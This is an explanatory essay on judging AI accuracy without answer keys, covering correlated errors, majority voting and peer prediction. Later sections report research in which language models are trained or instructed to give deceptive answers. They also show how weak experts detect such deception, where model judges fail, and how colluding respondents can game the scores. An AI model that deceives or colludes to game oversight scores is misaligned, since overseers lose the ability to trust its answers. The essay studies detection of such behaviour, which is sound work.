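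The estimates are sensitive to chance variation in the agreement rates. If B and C happened to agree on 65% of the photographs instead of 62%, the estimate of A's accuracy would drop from 90% to 86%. Jaffe and colleagues prove that such errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of questions (here, photographs), so halving the errors takes four times as many.

### From medical tests to classifiers

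The statisticians Dawid and Skene published an early solution in 1979. Their method starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority's, and uses it to estimate how accurate each source is. It then uses those accuracies to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Jaffe and colleagues point out that the final estimates may be better than any similar ones but not the best possible.

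Medical researchers had the same problem with diagnostic tests, since confirming some diagnoses would require an autopsy. In *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data*, Evans (2022) explains a solution that Hui and Walter found in 1980, which needs only two tests. Each test has a sensitivity, the share of ill people it detects, and a specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. The two sensitivities, the two specificities and the share of people who are ill make five unknowns. Giving both tests to one population produces four combinations of results, but once the total is known, only three of the four counts can vary freely. Giving both tests to a second population, in which the disease is more or less common, adds three more such counts and only one more unknown, so there are six counts for six unknowns. This works only if the tests are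 equally accurate in both populations and err independently.

Evans applies the approach to AI classifiers and advises choosing two that work on different principles, so that they do not err for the same reasons. In his example, a developer worries that a classifier has become less accurate since training and compares it with a second classifier on 150 new cases. The two agree on 140. The developer combines this result with earlier test results and estimates an accuracy of about 94%. But both classifiers were trained on the same data. If the world has since changed in a way that causes both to make the same errors, they will still agree and the estimate will stay high.

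Jaffe and colleagues extend the three-system method to cases where one answer is more common than the other. Two systems that said "later" about every photograph would agree 100% of the time, and the simple formula would make them look perfect. Jaffe and colleagues therefore use the covariance between two systems' answers, which measures whether the answers vary together from question to question. If the answers are coded as 1 and −1, then

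covariance of systems i and j = (1 − b²)(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)

Here π is the average of a system's sensitivity and specificity, and b is the share of questions whose right answer is 1 minus the share whose right answer is −1. Systems that always answer "later" have a covariance of zero, so the method correctly rates them as no better than guessing.

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) adds logical checks like those that apply to a single system. In one example, a program reads web pages and sorts phrases into categories such as "city" and "animal". Nothing can be both, and rules like this can sometimes eliminate the mirror solution. Most phrases name neither a city nor an animal, so reversing every answer would put them in both categories. On four real datasets, the estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracies.

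### How shared errors imitate accuracy

All of these methods treat agreement as a sign of accuracy, so they overestimate the accuracy of systems that share mistakes. Suppose A, B and C each label 70% of the photographs correctly. A and B come from the same developer and agree on 90% of them, while C errs independently and agrees with each of the others on 58%. The formula would estimate that A and B are 95% accurate and C only 59%, so the archivist would discard C, the only system that errs independently.

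With three systems, she has no way of noticing. A fourth system would give her six agreement rates for four unknowns, so she could check whether the rates are consistent with each other. This check would not expose a mistake that every system makes. Suppose that all the systems misdate the same 20% of photographs, perhaps because these are modern prints in an old style, and that they err independently 10% of the time on the rest. Each pair would then agree on 85.6% of the photographs, which fits the formula perfectly with an accuracy of 92%, although the true accuracy is 72%.

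### Whether language models err independently

*Error correlation* is the tendency of two systems to be wrong on the same questions, or wrong in the same way. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the second kind in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to calculate how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong.

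| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected if models chose wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers somewhat more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated systems would choose the same wrong answer more often than the last column suggests. The cause of the agreement matters little to a user, who is misled either way.

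Kim and colleagues also graded models using another model's answers as the key. The grader overrated less accurate models because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested whether newer models err on the same questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better response from pairs for which people had already established the preferred one. On 400 pairs from a general benchmark, the models were 92% accurate on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, they were only 71% accurate, and the correlation was 0.60.

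These figures show how badly the three-system method could go wrong. The last two columns of the table assume, for simplicity, that the three models are equally accurate:

| Questions | True accuracy | Error correlation | Agreement between two models | Accuracy inferred from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 92% | 0.56 | 93.5% | 97% |
| Safety | 71% | 0.60 | 83.5% | 91% |

The inferred accuracy is most misleading on the safety questions, where the models are least accurate and users most need a warning.

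### Three forecasters or one

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which had known outcomes. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.77.

A standard formula converts such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent sources. If n forecasters' errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. For independent forecasters it would be σ²/n. The number of independent forecasters who would do as well is therefore

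n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

Averaging the three models' forecasts reduces the variance of the error by about 15%, compared with 67% for three independent forecasters.

Spiro concludes that the models amount to "a single oracle with noise". But the correlation between their errors overstates how similar the models are, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. Forecasters who gave the same coin tosses a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors without making a mistake. Spiro also compares the models with people, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, not from these questions.

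Bad luck does not seem to explain all the models' errors, though. The combined forecast of Metaculus users had a Brier score of 0.084, while the models scored between 0.161 and 0.183 (lower is better). The users may have done better partly because they could follow the news, while the models received only the question and some background.

### Majority votes

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters are each right more than half the time and err independently, a large enough majority will almost certainly be right. For this reason, many developers ask several models the same question and take the most common answer.

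*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, each with four options. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right on about 98% of questions.

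In Manrique and colleagues' study, the 15 models averaged 74.6% and their majority vote beat 11 of them, so a user who would otherwise have picked a model at random had good reason to prefer the vote. The study concludes that majority voting does not help. That is true for someone who already knows which model is best, but finding that out required an answer key.

They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and infer that the models collectively "know" the answers. This is much weaker evidence than it appears, because if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

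Adding more voters does not remove errors that the voters share. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives a formula for the error that remains however many models vote. In its set-up, a common factor, such as how misleading a question is, accounts for a share ρ of the variation that determines whether a model errs. If each model has accuracy α, the vote's error rate cannot fall below

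Φ[Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With models that are 80% accurate and a common factor that accounts for half the variation, even an unlimited number of voters would be wrong about 12% of the time.

The correlation between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group is wrong at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 15 models in one group were wrong on 16 of 480 questions, far more than a standard statistical model predicts from the pairwise correlations. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have got those questions right.

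### Choosing systems that fail separately

Consulting models from different companies may reduce shared errors, but the evidence is mixed. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images and found that their results had a correlation of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. Hossain and colleagues found hardly any difference among leading models, with error correlations of 0.40 within the same company and 0.42 across companies.

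Hossain and colleagues had more success combining leading models with smaller, openly available ones, whose errors correlated at only 0.07 with those of the leading models. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were only about 66% accurate, and the 11 models together voted correctly 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a group of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. A user therefore cannot choose a group by its independence alone. They recommend measuring the judges' accuracy and shared mistakes on a small set of questions with trusted answers.

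Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict which models would fail together without using an answer key. They collected about 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how much two models' texts had in common by compressing them. A compression program saves space by exploiting repeated patterns, so two similar texts take up less space together than they do apart. If C is the compressed size, the distance between texts x and y is

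[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

For example, if two texts compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately and to 1,900 bytes together, the distance is 900/1,200, or 0.75. If they compress to 1,300 bytes together, it is 0.25. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance they could reproduce with scrambled versions of the texts, which left differences in how the models order words and characters.

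They compared this measure with how often models gave the same wrong answers on ten benchmarks, allowing for how likely other models were to give each wrong answer. After adjusting for the models' ability and how similar their responses were in meaning, pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer mistakes on all ten benchmarks, with an average rank correlation of −0.216. The most different pairs shared mistakes about half as often as the most similar pairs, but still more often than expected by chance.

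The measure would help someone choose a second system for questions nobody can check, since it requires only samples of writing. But a correlation of −0.216 is too weak to establish that two particular models are independent, and Tieman and Markou have not tested whether groups chosen this way give better answers.

### Asking one system repeatedly

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a user can also ask the same model a question several times. Self-consistency takes the most common of the answers. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread:

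entropy = −Σ sₖ log₂ sₖ

where sₖ is the share of answers in group k. Ten answers that all mean the same have an entropy of 0, while a split of six to four has an entropy of 0.97. A high value warns the user that the model's answer depends heavily on chance.

Neither method detects a mistake that the model makes consistently. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and has a misconception that affects 20% of them. It answers those correctly 10% of the time and the rest correctly 90% of the time. A single answer is then right 74% of the time, and a vote among many attempts raises that to 80% but no higher. On both kinds of question, nine in ten attempts give the same answer, so the entropy is the same whether the model knows the answer or has the misconception.

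If the user treated each attempt as a separate system and applied the agreement formula, she would estimate the model's accuracy at 90%. On the questions affected by the misconception, its true accuracy is the mirror solution, 10%. Zhang and colleagues found that 60% of wrong answers were highly consistent, as one would expect from misconceptions of this kind.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separated random from stable error in 15 small models' rough estimates of unknown quantities. One model's repeated estimates varied almost independently around its average for the question, so averaging them removed the random error. The stable error remained, and different models' averages tended to be wrong in the same direction. The correlation between their stable errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 when the calculation gave less weight to extreme values.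 Averaging across models shrank these errors by a factor of between 1.0 and 1.7, whereas independent errors would have shrunk by a factor of between 2.8 and 3.9, depending on the analysis.

A mistake in the answer key can also make models appear to share an error. The study flagged 5.5% of the answers in its key as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the shared error by only about 5%.

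Developers have tried to make repeated attempts more independent by varying the instructions. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes an unsuccessful effort to do this for competition mathematics, using prompts that suggested different strategies, such as working backwards or trying small cases first. By the paper's calculation, eight attempts whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones.

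### Agreement with the user

People who have no other measure of an AI system's accuracy often compare its answers with their own. Lu and Yin (2021) studied this in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. They asked online workers to predict whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. The workers made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer.

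Lu and Yin first gave participants 20 questions on which people in a pilot study had felt confident and mostly agreed, though the majority answer was sometimes wrong. They set the model to agree with the majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of these questions, and participants never learned whether it was right. On the next ten questions, participants' reliance on the model depended significantly on how often it had agreed with them.

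In a second experiment, participants also learned the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 questions. Their reliance then depended mostly on that figure and no longer on agreement. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), however, found that even participants who received feedback after every question trusted advisors more for agreeing with them. Without feedback, participants' reported trust followed agreement and not accuracy, although changes in their confidence showed that accuracy also had some influence.

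Using agreement in this way is reasonable if the user's errors are independent of the AI's, because she can then take the place of one of the systems in the formula. If she is right 80% of the time and the AI agrees with her 74% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time. The formula also explains why it makes sense to concentrate on questions she feels sure of, provided her confidence is justified:

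| The user's accuracy | Agreement with a 60% accurate AI | Agreement with a 90% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 51% | 54% |
| 90% | 58% | 82% |

A user can easily tell a good AI from a poor one by how often each agrees with her on questions she usually gets right. This doesn't work on questions where she is barely better than guessing, because she will agree with both almost equally often. If she is overconfident, she will underrate a good AI. For example, a user who is right 80% of the time but thinks she is right 90% of the time would take 74% agreement as a sign that the AI is 80% accurate, when it is actually 90% accurate.

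Martinez and Tenev (2020), in *Optimal Echo Chambers*, show that favouring like-minded sources can be rational for people who do not know which sources are accurate. Their argument concerns news and conversation, but it also applies to estimates from software. In an invented example, a seller expects her house to fetch $500,000, with a standard deviation of $10,000. Half of the available valuation tools are accurate, with a standard deviation of $5,000, and half are inaccurate, with one of $50,000. She does not know which kind she is using. If all the errors follow a normal distribution, she should respond to the tool's figure as follows:

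| How far the tool's figure is above hers | Chance that the tool is accurate | How much she should raise her estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 82% | $0 |
| $10,000 | 76% | $6,200 |
| $20,000 | 50% | $8,400 |
| $40,000 | 1% | $1,800 |

A figure $40,000 above her estimate should move her less than one $10,000 above it, because it almost certainly comes from an inaccurate tool. A figure identical to hers is the most credible but gives her no reason to change her estimate. Martinez and Tenev find that the best range of sources balances credibility against usefulness, and that listening to a wider range can slow learning.

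Their result depends on the source's errors being independent of the user's. If the seller and the tool both based their figures on the sale of a neighbour's house, their agreement would be little evidence that either was right. Lu and Yin similarly warn that people will rely too much on models that share their biases and too little on models that could correct them.

Language models learn from human writing, so they may well share people's mistakes. Spiro found that the models' average biases in different subject areas had a 0.87 correlation with those of human forecasters before ChatGPT's release. But the comparison covered only five subject areas, and the resemblance disappeared in later questions. A user can at least avoid creating agreement herself by asking the AI before she tells it her own answer. She will learn most from questions whose answers she has already checked, because when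 her own accuracy is 100%, the agreement rate is the AI's accuracy on those questions.

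## Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

Two respondents may agree because they are both right or because they share a mistake. Agreement is an even worse guide to correctness when respondents know they will be rewarded for it, because each can gain by guessing what the others will say. Peer prediction instead rewards an answer for how much it helps predict other respondents' answers, without an answer key.

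Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) designed the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* for product reviews, grant panels and other settings where nobody can check a report against an independent outcome. In some of these settings the report itself determines the outcome. For example, a member of an admissions committee who rates a student poorly may be able to veto that student, which makes the rating self-fulfilling.

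### Two raters and one product

In Miller and colleagues' example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one satisfies 85% of buyers and a bad one 45%, so 65% are satisfied overall. Suppose Anna and Ben have both bought the product and report on it without seeing each other's reports. A computer that knows these percentages uses Anna's report to predict Ben's. If she reports that she is satisfied, the chance that Ben is satisfied rises to 71%. If she reports that she is dissatisfied, it falls to

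(0.5 × 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.35 = 54%

Suppose Anna is dissatisfied. Ben is still more likely than not to be satisfied, so a reward for agreeing with him would give her a reason to lie. Peer prediction gives her this score instead:

Anna's score = ln P(Ben's report | Anna's report)

If Ben is honest, Anna can expect a score of −0.69 for telling the truth and −0.75 for lying. Telling the truth scores better because, as with the Brier score, a forecaster does best on average by stating her real probabilities, and an honest report leads the computer to the same probabilities Anna would reach herself. The scores are negative because they are logarithms of probabilities, but adding a constant to every score would not change anyone's incentives.

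Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither rater can gain by being the only one to change strategy. But it is not the only equilibrium:

| Anna's report | Anna satisfied, Ben honest | Anna dissatisfied, Ben honest | Ben always reports "satisfied" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" | −0.60 | −0.75 | −0.34 |
| "Dissatisfied" | −0.66 | −0.69 | −0.62 |

If either Anna or Ben always reports "satisfied" regardless of what they think, the other's best response is to do the same. Their reports then contain no information about the product, yet each rater scores −0.34, which is higher than the average of −0.63 when both are honest.

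Miller and colleagues acknowledge that raters could collude. They suggest funding each rater's payment from another rater's, which requires at least three raters and prevents them from all gaining together. They also suggest choosing which raters to compare only after the reports are in, and asking an outside expert to evaluate the product if the ratings look suspicious.

Anna also has a reason to lie if she has information about Ben that the computer lacks. For example, an economist on a grant panel may score better by praising a proposal she considers weak if she knows that the computer scientists on the panel will like it.

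### The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, which he published in 2004, does not require the organiser to know the percentages beforehand. Respondents answer a question and also predict how others will answer it. Each answer earns

ln(share of respondents who gave it / average share they predicted)

where the average is a geometric mean. A separate score rewards accurate predictions. The method therefore favours answers that are more common than respondents expected. If there are many respondents and they start from the same prior, honest answers are an equilibrium. MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* lists applications to chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting.

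In slides for *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), Qiu, Carroll and Allen use a question from the 1982 SAT, an American university entrance test, to show why these predictions are informative. The question asks how many times a circle of radius 1 rotates as it rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3 and returns to its starting point. The correct answer is 4, but the obvious answer is 3, and the person who set the question got it wrong. Someone who knows that the answer is 4 can guess that many people will say 3, while people who say 3 have little reason to expect anyone to say 4.

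Suppose 30% of a large class answer 4 and predict that 20% of the class will do so. The other 70% answer 3 and predict that 5% of the class will answer 4.

| Answer | Share who gave it | Average predicted share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 90% | −0.25 |
| 4 | 30% | 7.6% | +1.38 |

The correct answer scores higher even though most of the class got the question wrong. But if everyone answered 3 and expected everyone else to do the same, that answer would score 0, as would a correct answer that everyone gave and expected.

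### Language models as respondents

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* applies peer prediction to language models. Several models, called participants, answer a question. Another model, called the expert, predicts their answers, and it can be much weaker than they are. To score one participant, "Alice", against another, "Bob", the researchers follow four steps:

1. They show the expert three earlier questions with both participants' answers, then the new question with Alice's answer.
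2. They calculate the probability that the expert would produce Bob's actual answer word for word.
3. They repeat the calculation without showing the expert any of Alice's answers.
4. They subtract one logarithm from the other:

Alice's score = ln P(Bob's answer | Alice's answer) − ln P(Bob's answer)

If Alice's answer raises the probability of Bob's from 20% to 60%, she scores ln 3, or 1.10. If it lowers the probability from 20% to 10%, she scores −0.69. The participants take turns in both roles. Their answers were typically 300–1,000 words long and consisted mostly of reasoning, so the score depends much more on the reasoning than on the final answer.

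Subtracting the second term reduces the incentive to give uninformative answers. If Anna and Ben always report "satisfied" and the expert has this information, it can predict Ben's report perfectly without Anna's, so she scores 0. If they reported honestly, they would score about 0.015 on average. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models have the same prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives them a higher score.

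However, the proof assumes that the expert knows the participants' strategy. If it treated their empty reports as honest, each participant would earn ln(0.71/0.65), or about 0.09, six times the reward for honesty. The three earlier questions give the expert some chance to detect the pattern.

Qiu and colleagues consider a shared prior unrealistic, so they prove a second result for models whose priors differ but come from the same distribution. With enough participants and experts, no participant can expect to gain more than a small amount ε by lying while the others are honest. The theorem guarantees this with probability 1 − δ if the numbers of participants and experts are each at least

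(16(I + L)/ε) × ln[(I + L)/ε + K/δ]

The bound I limits how strongly one participant's answer can predict another's, the bound L limits how much the models' priors can differ, and K is the number of possible answers. For a question with four options, setting I = L = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 gives about 1,500 participants and as many experts. Smaller groups may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover the main training experiment, which used four participants and one expert.

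### Repairing a deceptive model

For that experiment, Qiu and colleagues gathered 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, with known answers that they hid from the scoring process. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate, and then tried to repair it.

Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B served as participants, one of them instructed to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which has only 135 million parameters. The researchers paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs to prefer the high-scoring answer. They then checked its new answers against the hidden answer key and found that it had recovered most of its lost accuracy.

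They also tried the more common method of using a model as a judge, and asked it to rate each answer from 1 to 10. Training on these ratings worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

This is good evidence that a very weak model can help undo deceptive training, but not that peer prediction can teach a model anything it had not already learned, since the same training had little effect on an undamaged Llama model. Because one of the four participants was a deceiver, the low-scoring answers were probably often the deceptive ones, so the training may mainly have taught the model to stop deceiving.

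### Weak experts and stronger deceivers

In another set of experiments, Qiu and colleagues told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers, then tested how well the scores separated the two. The experts ranged from 0.135 to 7 billion parameters and the participants from 2 to 27 billion. Peer prediction detected deception better as the participants grew larger relative to the expert, and still worked when they were over 100 times its size. Judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

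Qiu and colleagues attribute this to how much the expert depends on Alice. A capable expert can work out much of Bob's answer alone, so Alice's honesty has little effect on its prediction. A weak expert needs her help, so an honest answer improves its prediction a lot and a deceptive one harms it more.

The pattern is less regular in another test with two participants, one honest and one deceptive. The table shows how often the honest participant scored higher, for two of the participant models. Random guessing would give 50%.

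| Expert | Participants with 7 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B) | Participants with 1.5 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-1.5B) |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 78.5% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80.3% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.1% | 80.6% |

The best result came from an expert more than four times as large as the participants, and one expert did worse than guessing when the participants were about twice its size. So a user can't choose a good expert just by picking a small one.

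### Honest answers and correct answers

In the deception tests, the researchers knew the labels because they had written the instructions. A model that follows instructions to be honest can still be wrong, so Qiu and colleagues also measured how well the scores predicted whether individual answers were correct. The table gives the correlations. A negative correlation means that higher-scoring answers were more often wrong.

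| Size of expert or judge (billions of parameters) | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did better than the judge with the three smallest models, but the judge did better with the three largest. The judge's best score also beat peer prediction's best score.

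Comparing a continuous score with a right-or-wrong label explains only a small part of why the correlations are low. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to this comparison, which they say keeps the correlation low even if the score separates right from wrong answers perfectly. But if the scores were normally distributed and half the answers were correct, perfect separation would give a correlation of about 0.80.

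Averaging scores and accuracy over whole subject areas raised the correlation to 0.50. The correlation was 0.82 in biology, 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The averages are more useful for comparing models across a subject than for deciding whether to believe one answer. The method did best in mathematics and science, where people can often check answers in other ways.

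### Falsehoods that predict well

In an invented example, three models answer a yes-or-no medical question. Two were trained on the same outdated textbook and wrongly answer "yes", while the third correctly answers "no". The expert has no answer of its own, but it has learned from earlier questions that the first two models agree with each other 95% of the time and with the third 80% of the time.

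| Answer | Score against one of the first two models | Score against the other model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (wrong) | ln(0.95/0.5) = +0.64 | ln(0.20/0.5) = −0.92 | −0.14 |
| "No" (correct) | −0.92 | −0.92 | −0.92 |

A wrong answer can score higher than a correct one if it better predicts the other models' answers. This could easily happen, because leading models share many of their mistakes.

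Qiu and colleagues tested something similar by making one, two or three of four participants deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive participants scored higher than the honest ones once they made up half the group. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, the honest participants still scored higher when half the group was deceptive, but the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

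The method doesn't depend only on similarity to the majority. It still worked when the participants came from three model families and half of them were deceptive, and when the deceptive model had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. But even if the method detects lies, it may miss a misconception that all the models share, because the misconception leads them to the same wrong answer, while lies invented separately may differ.

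Peer prediction can also fail to reward a correct answer if only one participant has the information behind it, because that information doesn't help to predict anyone else's answer. In their slides, Qiu and colleagues recommend large and diverse groups to guard against both this problem and collusion, but call such measures "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

### Choosing an expert

A user could try peer prediction on questions without an answer key by collecting answers from several systems and running a small open model as the expert. The expert has to output probabilities, a feature that *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) says AI providers support inconsistently, but the other systems only have to supply text. The method ranks the answers, so one comes first even if all of them are wrong.

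Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on a small set of tasks with known answers. The choice matters because the correlation with correctness ranged from 0.19 to −0.16 depending on the expert. Their results come from a single team and from models released in 2024 or earlier, so a user of newer systems would have to repeat the test. If she has no known answers in her subject, she could use some from another subject, but an expert that works in mathematics may fail in the humanities. Two experts might then rank the same answers in opposite orders, and she could not tell which ranking to believe.
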